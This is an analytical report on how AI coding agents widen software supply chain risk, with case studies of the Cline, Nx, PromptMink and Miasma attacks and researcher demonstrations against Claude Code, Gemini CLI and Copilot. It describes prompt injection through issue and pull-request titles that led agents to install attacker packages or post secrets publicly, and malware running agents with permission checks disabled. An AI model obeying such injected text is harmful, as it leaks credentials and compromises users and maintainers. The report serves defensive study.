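# AI agents and the software supply chain: how they widen the attack surface, and how to analyse their trust boundaries

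## Software supply chains, AI agents and trust boundaries

A software supply chain is everything used to make a program and deliver it to its users: the source code, the outside components that developers build on, the tools that turn code into a finished package, and the services that distribute the package. Much of it comes from people the developers don't know. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) cites an analysis by the software company Synopsys in which open-source components made up about 80% of the code in a typical codebase. In a supply chain attack, an attacker tampers with one of these components, tools or services so that users receive the compromised software through the usual channels.

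AI agents have recently become part of this chain. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running commands or editing files. Developers use agents to write code, install packages and sort through issues, which are reports and requests that anyone can post on a public project's page. The agents therefore read text and run components written by strangers, often with access to a developer's credentials. This may widen the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out.

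### One package, from source to machine

Suppose a small team maintains a JavaScript library. The team keeps its source code on a hosting platform such as GitHub, in a repository, which stores the files and a history of every change. The library relies on dependencies, which are packages written by other people. Those packages have dependencies of their own, so a project that names ten packages may install hundreds.

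A package manager fetches packages. For JavaScript this is usually npm, which GitHub owns. Installing a package can also run code, because a package may carry install scripts, which are commands that the package manager executes during installation. Few packages need install scripts (mostly those that must compile C or C++ code), but *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) criticises npm for having long let every direct and indirect dependency run them. The attackers who compromised axios, a popular package for sending web requests, in March 2026 relied on this. They published a clean version of a helper package, published a malicious version eighteen hours later, and made the compromised axios release depend on it. Installing that release was enough to put a remote-control program on the developer's machine.

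npm's default has since changed. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) set out the new arrangement: npm lists the packages that have install scripts, the developer approves the ones to trust, and npm records the approvals in a file inside the project. Scripts without approval do not run. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the general release in July.

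When the library's maintainer accepts a change to the code, a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) workflow starts. This is an automated job that builds, tests or releases software in response to events in a repository. It fetches the dependencies again, on a machine that a hosting company provides, and produces the package. To publish the package it needs a publishing token, a string that the registry accepts as proof of the right to publish, so anyone who copies the token can publish too. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), a thief with a leaked npm token that skipped two-factor authentication could also take over an account, create further tokens and add a maintainer. Since July 2026 those steps require a person to answer a two-factor challenge. Maintainers can also opt for staged publishing, which GitHub introduced in May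 2026 and which holds each new version until someone approves it with a second factor.

The registry is the public catalogue from which users install packages. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, an industry specification for supply chain security) describes it as turning a package name, which can point to different things over time, into one fixed file. Publishing an update changes which file the name points to. Users whose projects are set to use the newest compatible version receive the new file at their next install, most of them without deciding to.

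An attacker who controls one link in the supply chain can reach users without attacking them directly, because each later link takes in what the earlier one produced and passes it along. Kalu and Davis point out that the big registries concentrate this risk, since one compromised package or maintainer account can affect thousands or even millions of systems, and that machines start a significant share of the downloads. SLSA gives real examples of attacks on many of the links. Intruders broke into the PHP project's source server and added two malicious changes. Someone used leaked credentials to replace a file that customers of Codecov, a testing service, downloaded directly. Another attacker uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a well-known tool.

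In an attack discovered in December 2020, intruders had planted a program in the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software. The program added malicious code to the company's Orion product during the build. SolarWinds then signed the altered product with its valid signature, and around 18,000 organisations received it as a routine update.

A compromise can also spread from one package to others through a developer's machine. Developers install other people's packages and create their own on the same machine, which usually holds tokens. According to GitHub, attackers use install scripts to steal credentials immediately instead of waiting for someone to run the package. They can then use the stolen credentials to publish packages under the victim's name and repeat the attack on whoever installs them.

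This report uses three standard terms for defences. Pinning fixes a component to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Signing uses a private key to tie a producer's identity to a file, so anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where, how and from what source a build platform made an artefact (any file that the supply chain handles).

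### What an agent does and what it loads

With an ordinary chatbot, a programmer asks for code, pastes in the answer, compiles it, and comes back with the error message. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes how an agent removes the person from that loop. The model can answer with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run a command. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that loads its context, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions. It carries out the request and returns the output to the model, which then chooses another action, and this repeats until the task is finished. If a library is missing, the agent can install it without asking anyone.

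An agent's authority is what it can do with the credentials and tools it holds. On a personal laptop, that is typically whatever the user can do, including using saved logins. Harnesses can ask for confirmation before each command. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that this works when the user really checks, but expect that most developers would switch to "allow all" sooner or later. They build such tools themselves but offer no measurements to support this judgement. It does fit the reason people use agents, since an agent that needs approval for every step is not much faster than a chatbot.

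Besides packages, agents load several kinds of component made for them. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task, such as preparing a release in a particular format. A plugin is an installable add-on for an agent or an editor, and may bundle skills, tools and code. An MCP server is a program that offers agents tools, such as ticket search or database queries, through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is kept in a repository and read by agents as guidance on how to work there, so anyone who can edit the file can change that guidance.

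### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent act for the text's author instead of its user. The agent may read this text in an issue, a web page, a source code comment, or the output of a command.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives commands and data in one sequence of text and has no separate mechanism for sorting them. Before each step, the harness assembles this sequence from its own standing instructions, the user's request, the instruction files, and whatever the agent has read so far. Markers show where each part came from, and training makes models more inclined to follow the user than a sentence in some file. But the markers are themselves part of the input, and the right wording can sometimes overcome the learned tendency to follow the user.

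Command injection is a related problem in older software. In the classic analysis, which Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) recall in *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps*, an application treats a user's input as plain text while a downstream interpreter treats it as commands. Programmers can reliably prevent this in databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that the data cannot become part of the command. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be inside a language model, because a bug report is supposed to influence what the agent does next, and an agent that let nothing it read affect its actions would be useless.

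Telling an agent in advance what it must not do helps only somewhat. Vyskočil and colleagues report, from their own and others' experience, that agents obey such prohibitions only some of the time, and that no current training method can guarantee obedience. How often a given model follows instructions in injected text is a separate question that only experiments can answer.

### Trust boundaries, zero trust and the confused deputy

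Security engineers analysed untrusted input well before AI agents existed. One method is threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. The analyst draws a data-flow diagram, with boxes for the programs and people and arrows for the data that moves between them. A line across an arrow marks a trust boundary, a point where data or control passes between parties that have different privileges or are trusted to different degrees. At each crossing, the analyst goes through a list of threats and assigns controls. The best-known list is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Authentication is the usual control against spoofing, and signing is the usual control against tampering with code.

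Kim and colleagues add a useful clarification. The boundary is not the interface through which the data travels; it is the change in security assumptions between the two sides. That matters for agents, because a single interface, the model's input, receives text from parties with very different claims to trust. The user's request and a stranger's issue arrive through the same channel. (An analyst can rank each source by the least trusted party able to write to it, which gives the source's integrity level.)

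Counting trust boundaries gives a rough idea of exposure, and Kalu and Davis do this for package distribution. When a producer gives a file directly to a user, two parties are involved. A registry makes three, and a mirror or company cache between the registry and the user makes four. The user must trust each added party not to have altered the file. An agent that picks the package, reads its documentation and runs its scripts adds a different kind of boundary crossing, because the package's author can now influence the agent's decisions as well as the files on disk.

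Zero trust is the principle that a system checks each request on its own evidence, regardless of the request's origin or any earlier approval, such as a successful login. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for enforcing accurate decisions about each access request, granting only the privileges the task needs, on a network assumed to be compromised. The older approach was to guard the perimeter and trust whoever was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* compares the trusted area to an airport boarding area, where all passengers who have passed the security checkpoint are trusted equally. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends keeping it as small as possible, with checks close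 to the resource they protect.

By default, an agent's working session is a large area of implicit trust. The developer logs in once and starts the agent, and every later command runs with that login, whether the developer or a web page prompted it. The NIST publication predates coding agents, but its rules cover applications and other non-human subjects as well as people, so the principle extends fairly easily to agents. The principle also allows for some trust. SLSA, which applies similar thinking to software artefacts, accepts that some trusted platforms are unavoidable, and recommends keeping them few and automatically verifying the many artefacts they produce.

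A program inside such a zone can become a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no right to touch those records gave the name of the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Nobody had stolen a password, and the permission check worked correctly, because the compiler was allowed to write there. The compiler had no way to separate the authority it held for its own purposes from the request it was serving.

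An agent under prompt injection is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the developer's credentials legitimately but serves someone else's purpose, so checking who is acting doesn't reveal the attack. The danger is greatest when an agent has broad authority and reads text that anyone can write. One example is a CI/CD workflow in which an agent reads public issues with publishing credentials within reach, the kind of setup behind the 2026 attack on the coding agent Cline.

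### Three changes to test

One testable claim about how agents change supply chain risk is that text which used to be inert can now cause actions. A malicious sentence in an issue once did harm only if a person read it, believed it and acted on it. Machines have always executed build files, and people have long pasted commands from web pages without much thought, but those risks were limited to particular files and mistakes, whereas any prose an agent can read could trigger an action. The claim is wrong if models nearly always ignore malicious text, or if harnesses prevent them from doing harm when they follow it.

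Another claim is that agents remove the pause before an installation, when a person can notice a misspelt name or a project that appeared yesterday. An agent may install an unfamiliar package as one step among dozens. This loss can be overrated, since automated builds removed the pause years ago and many developers never used it. npm's new approval step for install scripts is a partial attempt to restore the pause, but an agent that can run any command can also run the approval command. A two-factor challenge is harder to bypass, provided that a person holds the second factor and the agent cannot access it.

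The remaining claim is that new kinds of component have entered the supply chain. Skills, plugins, MCP servers and instruction files reach developers much as packages do, through catalogues and repositories, and one could fairly call them dependencies. But unlike libraries, whose documentation is written for people, skills work largely through written instructions to the agent, and MCP servers send the model written descriptions of their tools. Both can therefore influence an agent before any of their code has run.

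## Recorded attacks on developers and build systems

Between August 2025 and June 2026, AI agents were involved in at least four supply chain attacks that security researchers or the affected projects described in detail. At Cline, an agent that read public issues probably gave the attacker a way into the build system. In the Nx compromise, malware ran agents that victims had already installed. PromptMink's malicious code entered a project through a commit (a recorded change to a repository) credited to a coding agent, and the Miasma worm planted configuration files that ran when a developer started a coding agent. All four attacks also relied on older methods such as stolen tokens and install scripts. Judging how much agents added requires finding the steps that depended on a model following an attacker's instructions.

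### Cline: from an issue title to a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent available as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow to triage new issues. The workflow ran on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and started Anthropic's model Claude with access to the project's files. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), attributes the danger to two settings that let any GitHub user trigger the workflow by opening an issue and let Claude run shell commands.

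The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness within days and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. The security company Aikido had already published the general pattern. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an outsider could use an issue to obtain Cline's publishing tokens.

The workflow copied each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and told the model to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to point to Cline's own repository but led to a fork, a copy of the repository under another account. When Claude issued the install command, npm ran Khan's install script from the package on the build machine without showing the script to the model.

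That code had few permissions at first. The triage job could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not change the source code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key for using Claude. To get further, an attacker would have to use the build cache, where workflows keep downloaded dependencies so that later runs don't have to download them again. On GitHub Actions, all workflows that run on a repository's main branch can read and write the same cache, even if nobody set them up to use it.

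GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But in November 2025 GitHub had begun removing the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB, rather than once every 24 hours. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered ones under the same names, within one run of the triage job.

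Cline also had a nightly workflow that published a test version at about 2 a.m. UTC. It loaded dependencies from the shared cache and held the publishing tokens for npm and two editor extension catalogues, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Altered dependencies could run code in this workflow and copy the tokens. The production workflow did not use the cache, but this did not protect production releases, because the nightly tokens could publish them too. Both extension catalogues tie a token to a publisher rather than a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and production releases.

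Khan reproduced only the first part of this route, in a copy of the repository. He reports that Claude ran the installation in every attempt but does not say how many he made. He had used the cache technique successfully in other investigations and worked out the remaining steps from Cline's public workflow files.

Cline did not act on Khan's report or on the messages he sent over the next five weeks. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within thirty minutes. The maintainers then replaced their publishing tokens, but for npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline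 replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release left the program itself unchanged but added an install script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release fourteen minutes after it appeared, and Cline released a clean version and deprecated 2.3.0 about eight hours later. StepSecurity's account, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. Automated builds and security scanners also download packages, so this is not a count of victims. Some machines did run the script, however. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

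Rizwan describes the harm as low. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data or tampered with its extensions. Likhith considers the harm more serious, because OpenClaw can run commands and read the whole disk, and its background service keeps running after a restart or after the user removes Cline. He also mentions a serious vulnerability in OpenClaw versions from before 29 January, but it probably did not matter, since the script fetched the latest version. Rizwan is right that nobody has shown any theft, but his statement that the installation posed no security risk is harder to accept, because people received a program with broad access to their machines without agreeing to it. The same token would also have allowed the attacker to replace Cline.

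### What is established about the Cline attacker

The security researcher Michael Bargury investigated the attack using an AI tool that searched public archives of GitHub activity. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), he reports finding a deleted issue, number 8904, from 28 January. The account that opened it was called glthub-actions, with a lowercase L in place of the "i" in "github". The issue's title was an instruction for Claude to install a package from that account's fork of Cline, in wording close to Khan's. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

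This was twelve days before Khan published. But he had tested in a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read his trial titles from 2 January. Bargury infers that the attacker found the method there, and the similar wording makes this likely.

Cline's public build records also contain evidence of the next step, cache poisoning. Khan had been watching the records and noticed odd failures in the nightly workflows between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by Cacheract, a cache-poisoning tool he had released himself. The failures fit convincingly between the issue on 28 January and the use of a stolen token on 17 February.

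The sequence still has gaps. None of the three reports includes a log of Claude following the instructions in issue 8904, and the relevant part of Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done. Bargury could not recover the script that the fake package would have downloaded, so nothing directly connects the account to the token used three weeks later. He has high confidence in his attribution, but the evidence better supports Khan's more cautious statement that the publisher was presumably whoever had exploited the flaw.

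Bargury also believes that glthub-actions belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for vulnerabilities in return for rewards. This is plausible, because the account had probed a test repository at the software company New Relic a day earlier and OpenClaw is not malware. However, publishing an altered package to thousands of users goes far beyond what bug bounty programmes normally permit.

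### Nx: malware that ran its victims' agents

Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. The attack on it in August 2025 also began with a title, but no agent read it. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) explains that an Nx workflow checked the titles of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The workflow inserted each title into a shell command without making it safe first. This allowed ordinary command injection, in which the build machine ran commands contained in a title.

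The attacker's commands ran in a workflow with the main project's permissions, and the repository still had an old GitHub default that gave such jobs a token able to change code. GitHub had switched new repositories to a safer default in February 2023 but had left existing ones unchanged. The attacker used the job's token to create a branch with an altered script and start the publishing workflow on it. The script then copied the npm token.

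On 26 August the attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Strumpflohner says they were available for four hours, while Kurmi (2025), writing for StepSecurity, says just over five, starting at about 22:32 UTC. The install script collected GitHub and npm tokens and the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It then published all of this data in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

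The script also looked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with options meant to switch off permission checks, and asked them to list files that might contain valuable information, such as keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to explore a victim's machine and steal data.

The agents contributed little to the attack's results. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analysed leaked data from more than a thousand cases. About half the victims had at least one of the agents installed, and some of these installations did not work because of missing credit or faulty settings. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The attackers revised their prompt twice during the attack, and the version that described the search as authorised penetration testing led to refusals. Gemini's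 default restriction to the working folder stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

The agents helped to steal data in less than a quarter of the cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the 20,000 files leaked this way, and no successful theft of cryptocurrency data. The whole attack exposed more than 2,000 distinct, verified secrets belonging to over 1,700 users, so the agents' searches account for perhaps one in twenty. This figure is rough because the two counts may cover slightly different groups of victims.

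The conventional code caused most of the damage. The attackers used the stolen GitHub tokens to publish more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. From 31 August they exposed about 500 more from a single organisation. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that contained them.

The Nx figures reflect the agents and prompts of August 2025, so they give little guidance on how the same attack would go today. An attacker who tested the prompt beforehand would probably do better. Later models are better at searching a disk, but they may also be more likely to refuse.

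### PromptMink: a dependency in a commit credited to Claude

An agent can also harm its user by choosing a bad package, even without hidden instructions. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, by Pezo (2026) of the security company ReversingLabs, describes a possible example. The incident is part of a campaign that he calls PromptMink and attributes to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. His team counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months from September 2025.

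The attackers arranged their packages in two layers. The outer packages, which served as bait, offered functions for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malicious code. Most of their dependencies were popular, legitimate packages, but a few contained the malware. When npm removed one of these malicious dependencies on 7 October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day, and then updated a bait package to use it. The bait could therefore keep its name and build up a reputation while the attackers replaced the malicious dependencies.

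The malware searched for configuration files, which often contain keys, and sent them to the attackers. Later versions also copied whole projects and installed an SSH key that let the attackers log in to the machine remotely. The attackers hid this code in compiled files, which people and language models can't easily read.

On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as co-author added one of the bait packages to openpaw-graveyard, a cryptocurrency trading agent apparently written for a programming competition. About a month earlier, a bot on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post about their work, had written that it used the same package for a function it needed.

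Pezo infers that the attackers wrote their packages to appeal to coding agents, and the packages' detailed, boastful descriptions fit that inference. He also states that the packages deceived agents more successfully than they deceived people. Two examples are too few to support that claim, especially without a count of the human developers who installed the same packages.

The credit to Claude suggests that Claude helped with the commit, but it does not show whether Claude or the developer chose the package. Such credits are also easy to falsify, and Panther (2026), another security company, reports a related campaign in which attackers made commits look like the work of trusted developers. The malware could have given its operators access to users' wallets and funds, but Pezo documents no stolen funds in this case. He does not say how long the trading agent contained the package. The wider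 campaign was still running when he published in late April.

If Claude did choose the package, the attack did not need prompt injection. The package offered the function the project needed, and its description listed that function. A defence that only scans text for suspicious instructions would have found none in that description.

### Miasma: configuration files that start a program

The attackers behind Miasma, a worm (malware that copies itself from one system to another) that spread through npm and GitHub in June 2026, used agents more mechanically. Miasma steals credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, then uses them to commit itself into every repository the victim can change. According to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (2026), it is a variant of an earlier worm whose code a group called TeamPCP had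 published in May.

The campaign began on 1 June with 32 official npm packages from Red Hat. Tenable estimated that these had between 80,000 and 117,000 downloads a week. The campaign widened on 3 June. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) reports 57 malicious npm packages in at least 286 versions, and reports that an attacker was also placing the worm directly in source repositories. One of these was the repository for mantine-datatable, a widely used component for displaying tables. The attacker's commit there was titled as a dependency update, but it added a 4.3 MB program and several small files to start it.

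SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* analyses seven kinds of launcher file from the campaign. Two of them, for the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, used a session-start hook, a setting that makes the harness run a command whenever a session opens. The command runs before the developer types anything and does not depend on the model's output. A similar setting started the program when a developer opened the folder in the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Three more launchers worked through package managers for JavaScript, PHP and Ruby and needed neither an agent nor an editor.

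Only the launcher for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, relied on a model following instructions. It was a file instructing the agent to run the program as a normal part of setting up the project. SafeDep does not report how often the agent ran the program.

Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code all ask whether to trust a new folder, and the planted commands run only after the developer agrees. SafeDep expects most developers to agree without reading the question. This is believable, but SafeDep gives no measurements. Some reports made the attack sound more automatic than it was. The Next Web, for example, wrote that a developer only had to copy an infected repository and open it in a coding agent.

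The trust question also protects newcomers better than regular contributors. Once a developer has trusted a folder, the hooks run in every later session, and Claude Code shows no new prompt even if the malicious commit arrives months later. Gemini CLI at least shows a new warning when a hook's command changes. Claude Code also skips the check when it runs without an interactive user, as in an automated job.

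SafeDep documented 121 affected repositories. On 11 June, eight days after the commits began, SafeDep's *Miasma Worm* reported that 123 repositories in 56 accounts still contained the live program. Most of the repositories cleaned by then had a security team. Florescu, who maintains mantine-datatable, said he was locked out of his GitHub account while anyone could still download the infected code from it.

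GitHub also disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. News reports often gave this as the number infected, but GitHub may have disabled some of them as a precaution. According to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), Microsoft said it had restored the repositories after a review and had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from them. The malware-analysis site OpenSourceMalware reported that GitHub contained this part of the attack in 105 seconds. None of these accounts includes the number of developers who lost credentials because an agent ran a planted hook.

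### Stolen credentials and agent software as an ordinary target

Attackers also target agent software as they would any other software, without needing to fool a model. In the last stage of the Cline attack, which did not involve Cline's own agent, someone used a valid token to publish version 2.3.0 with an added install script. npm ran the script on users' machines, as it then did for any package.

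Likhith and Rizwan disagree on one detail of that stage. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases of the program came through trusted publishing, which lets a project release to npm from an approved workflow without storing a long-lived token. Rizwan lists using only trusted publishing among the changes Cline made after the attack. Perhaps Cline had already adopted it but had not revoked the old token. That token was all the attacker needed, because npm still accepted it on 17 February.

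Coding agents are attractive targets because, as Khan points out, their editor extensions run with the user's full permissions. Cline had recently announced five million installs, and many editors update extensions automatically. An attacker who replaced Cline's extension would not have needed prompt injection on any of those machines.

Miasma's operators also entered through stolen credentials. Tenable points to a Red Hat employee's GitHub credential that a monitoring company had found on the dark web. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports that the attacker at Microsoft allegedly used credentials stolen in a breach a month earlier. The security company Cloudsmith suggested that Microsoft had never fully replaced them. The repositories that GitHub disabled included an OpenAI search demonstration and a project for fine-tuning language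 models, but most of those named in the reports were general developer tools. Nothing in the reports suggests that the attacker chose the repositories for their connection with AI.

Slow or incomplete revocation made several of these attacks worse. Cline's exposed npm token worked for eight days after the maintainers believed they had revoked it. After the Nx attack, Wiz found that almost 100 of the npm tokens leaked in the first phase, more than 40% of them, were still valid. Promptly replacing the stolen credentials and checking that the old ones no longer worked would have limited the damage, however the thieves had obtained them.

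### Base rates, undetected cases and the agent's share

Case reports describe attacks that at least partly succeeded, so they cannot give a success rate. Nobody has counted the malicious issues that triage agents read and ignored, or the developers who declined to trust a folder infected by Miasma. Khan's Cline tests used one model, Claude Opus 4.5, and he does not report how often other issue titles failed. Wiz's analysis of Nx is more useful because it records refusals and failed searches. But its sample includes only people whose data the malware published, which required a working GitHub command-line login on the machine.

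Undetected attacks are another problem. Cline's attacker was noticed after publishing a new version, which left a public record that automated monitoring could detect. If the attacker had kept the token without publishing anything, Cline might still have believed that it had revoked everything. The suspicious issue was open for about five minutes, and Bargury needed an archive to find it. In the Nx case, Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations whose data had leaked, and the vast majority had not known they were affected. Many of the published accounts also come from companies that sell security products. These companies have good access to evidence, but they also have a reason to write about attacks involving AI, which attract attention.

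It is also hard to say which attacks would have failed without an agent. At Cline, the agent was the only known way for a stranger's issue title to become a running command, so removing it would have closed that route. The later steps, which included cache poisoning and the use of a stolen long-lived credential, needed no agent. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists an attack on a Python project that involved both but began with a conventional flaw in a workflow. The account that targeted Cline had tried to exploit such a flaw at New Relic the day before by hiding commands in a branch name. Its owner seems to have been looking for any workflow that would run a stranger's text, and without the agent might have found another way into Cline or moved on to a different project.

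The Nx attackers got in without using an agent, and the conventional part of their malware would still have leaked most of the secrets. In the PromptMink case, nobody can now determine whether the developer of the trading agent would have picked the same package without AI help, so it is unclear whether that help made a difference. Miasma's operators could have spread the worm through npm packages, VS Code tasks and package-manager scripts alone. The agent hooks gave them more chances to run it, but the reports do not break down infections by launcher, so the number of victims the hooks added is unknown.

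## Vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated

Between December 2025 and September 2026, security researchers published a series of attacks they had devised against coding agents. A demonstration gives a more complete account than an investigation of a real attack, because the researcher sees every step, including how the model responded.

A demonstration shows that an attack can work under the conditions of the test, and one success is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. It does not measure how often the attack would succeed, because the researcher picks the target, can reword the malicious text until the model follows it, and rarely reports failed attempts. A survey would be needed to find out how many projects meet the test's conditions. The most useful details in each case are therefore what the attacker must control and what the victim must do.

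### Public text and agents that hold secrets

An agent in a CI/CD workflow may be able to access more than publishing tokens like Cline's. According to Microsoft (2026), a build machine may also receive cloud credentials, keys for outside services, and the token that GitHub issues to each job.

The weakness in Cline's triage workflow followed a pattern that Aikido had published in December 2025 as PromptPwnd. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that a workflow is vulnerable if it feeds text from issues, pull requests or commits to a model, gives the agent powerful credentials, and lets it run commands or edit the project's pages. Daelman tested Google's issue-triage workflow for Gemini CLI in a private copy of the repository, using test credentials.

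Google's workflow was already protected against the kind of command injection that let attackers into Nx. It passed each issue's title and body to the job as environment variables, so the shell would not treat them as commands, but the model still read the text. Daelman wrote an issue containing text presented as an addition to the project's instruction file. Gemini followed it and copied its own access key and the job's GitHub token into the body of the issue, where anyone could have read them if the repository was public.

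The workflow's settings listed only four commands for the agent: one to print text, and three to view, edit and comment on issues. These were enough to leak a secret, because an agent that can edit a public issue can publish the secret there. The attacker needed only a GitHub account, and the attack worked without any action from the maintainers after they set up the workflow. Google fixed the vulnerability within four days of Aikido's report.

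Daelman also states that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but withholds the details and notes that only some workflows were confirmed to be exploitable. Aikido sells a scanner for such flaws, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The equivalent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI were safer by default, since they ran only for users with permission to change the repository. A project had to change one setting to expose Claude Code's action (a ready-made workflow component) and two to expose Codex's. Daelman found that leaking a privileged token was "almost always possible" with Anthropic's protection turned off, but does not report the number of attempts.

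In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published similar attacks on three products. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists them as Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Guan called the method Comment and Control, a play on the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct malware. The attacks needed no such server. According to VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot*, the instructions arrived in ordinary GitHub content, and the secrets could leave through a comment or a commit.

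In the attack on Claude, Guan put the malicious instruction in a pull request's title, and the review tool posted its own access key as a comment. For Gemini, he used an issue title and then escalating instructions until the agent published its key. Copilot was a harder target because, according to Guan's write-up, which ThreatCluster reposted, GitHub had added three protections outside the model: it filtered the environment variables available to the agent, scanned for secrets, and used a firewall to restrict network connections. He bypassed all three. A firewall offers limited protection here because an agent that works on GitHub must be able to send data to GitHub.

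GitHub's defaults limit who can carry out the pull-request version. Strangers normally contribute from a fork, and VentureBeat notes that workflows using the ordinary pull-request trigger receive no secrets when the request comes from a fork. A project is exposed if it uses a different trigger that does supply secrets. Workflows that respond to issues lack this protection, as the attack on Cline showed.

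All three vendors paid Guan bounties, but none published a security advisory or requested a CVE, according to Claw Times, which cites The Register. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which scanners use to warn people running an affected version. Without one, maintainers had to learn about the problem from the news.

The same kind of attack can reach a developer's session. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes a flaw that the security company Orca found in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environments. When a developer opened a codespace from an issue, GitHub passed the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt. An attacker could hide instructions in the description and steal a token with control over the repository, but only if a developer opened a codespace from that issue.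 Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

### A permission check that accepted any app

Restricting an agent to trusted users works only if the harness identifies them correctly. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, describes how Anthropic's GitHub action failed to do so. The action checked that whoever triggered it could change the repository, but it let through every GitHub App, a type of automated account, without checking the app's permissions. Anyone can register an app, install it on their own repository, and use it to open an issue in any public project. Anthropic presumably assumed that only a repository's administrators would install apps on it.

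One of the action's two modes also checked that the account belonged to a person, but the mode Anthropic used for automatic triage did not. RyotaK wrote an issue description that looked like an error message and presented commands as the fix. Claude treated the error as real and ran the commands. Adnan Khan had used a similar disguise in his tests on Cline.

Claude Code allowed some simple file-reading commands without approval, and one of them could read the environment variables of the running process. These variables included credentials for requesting a signed statement of the job's identity from GitHub. Claude then wrote the credentials into the issue, using its tool for updating issues. An attacker could use them to obtain the signed statement and exchange it on Anthropic's server for a token that could change the repository's code and workflows.

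Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action for every project that used it. RyotaK's report shows a test commit made through the flaw. The spread to other projects is a reasonable inference, because Anthropic's examples load the action by the label v1 instead of pinning it, and anyone able to move that label could change the code these projects run.

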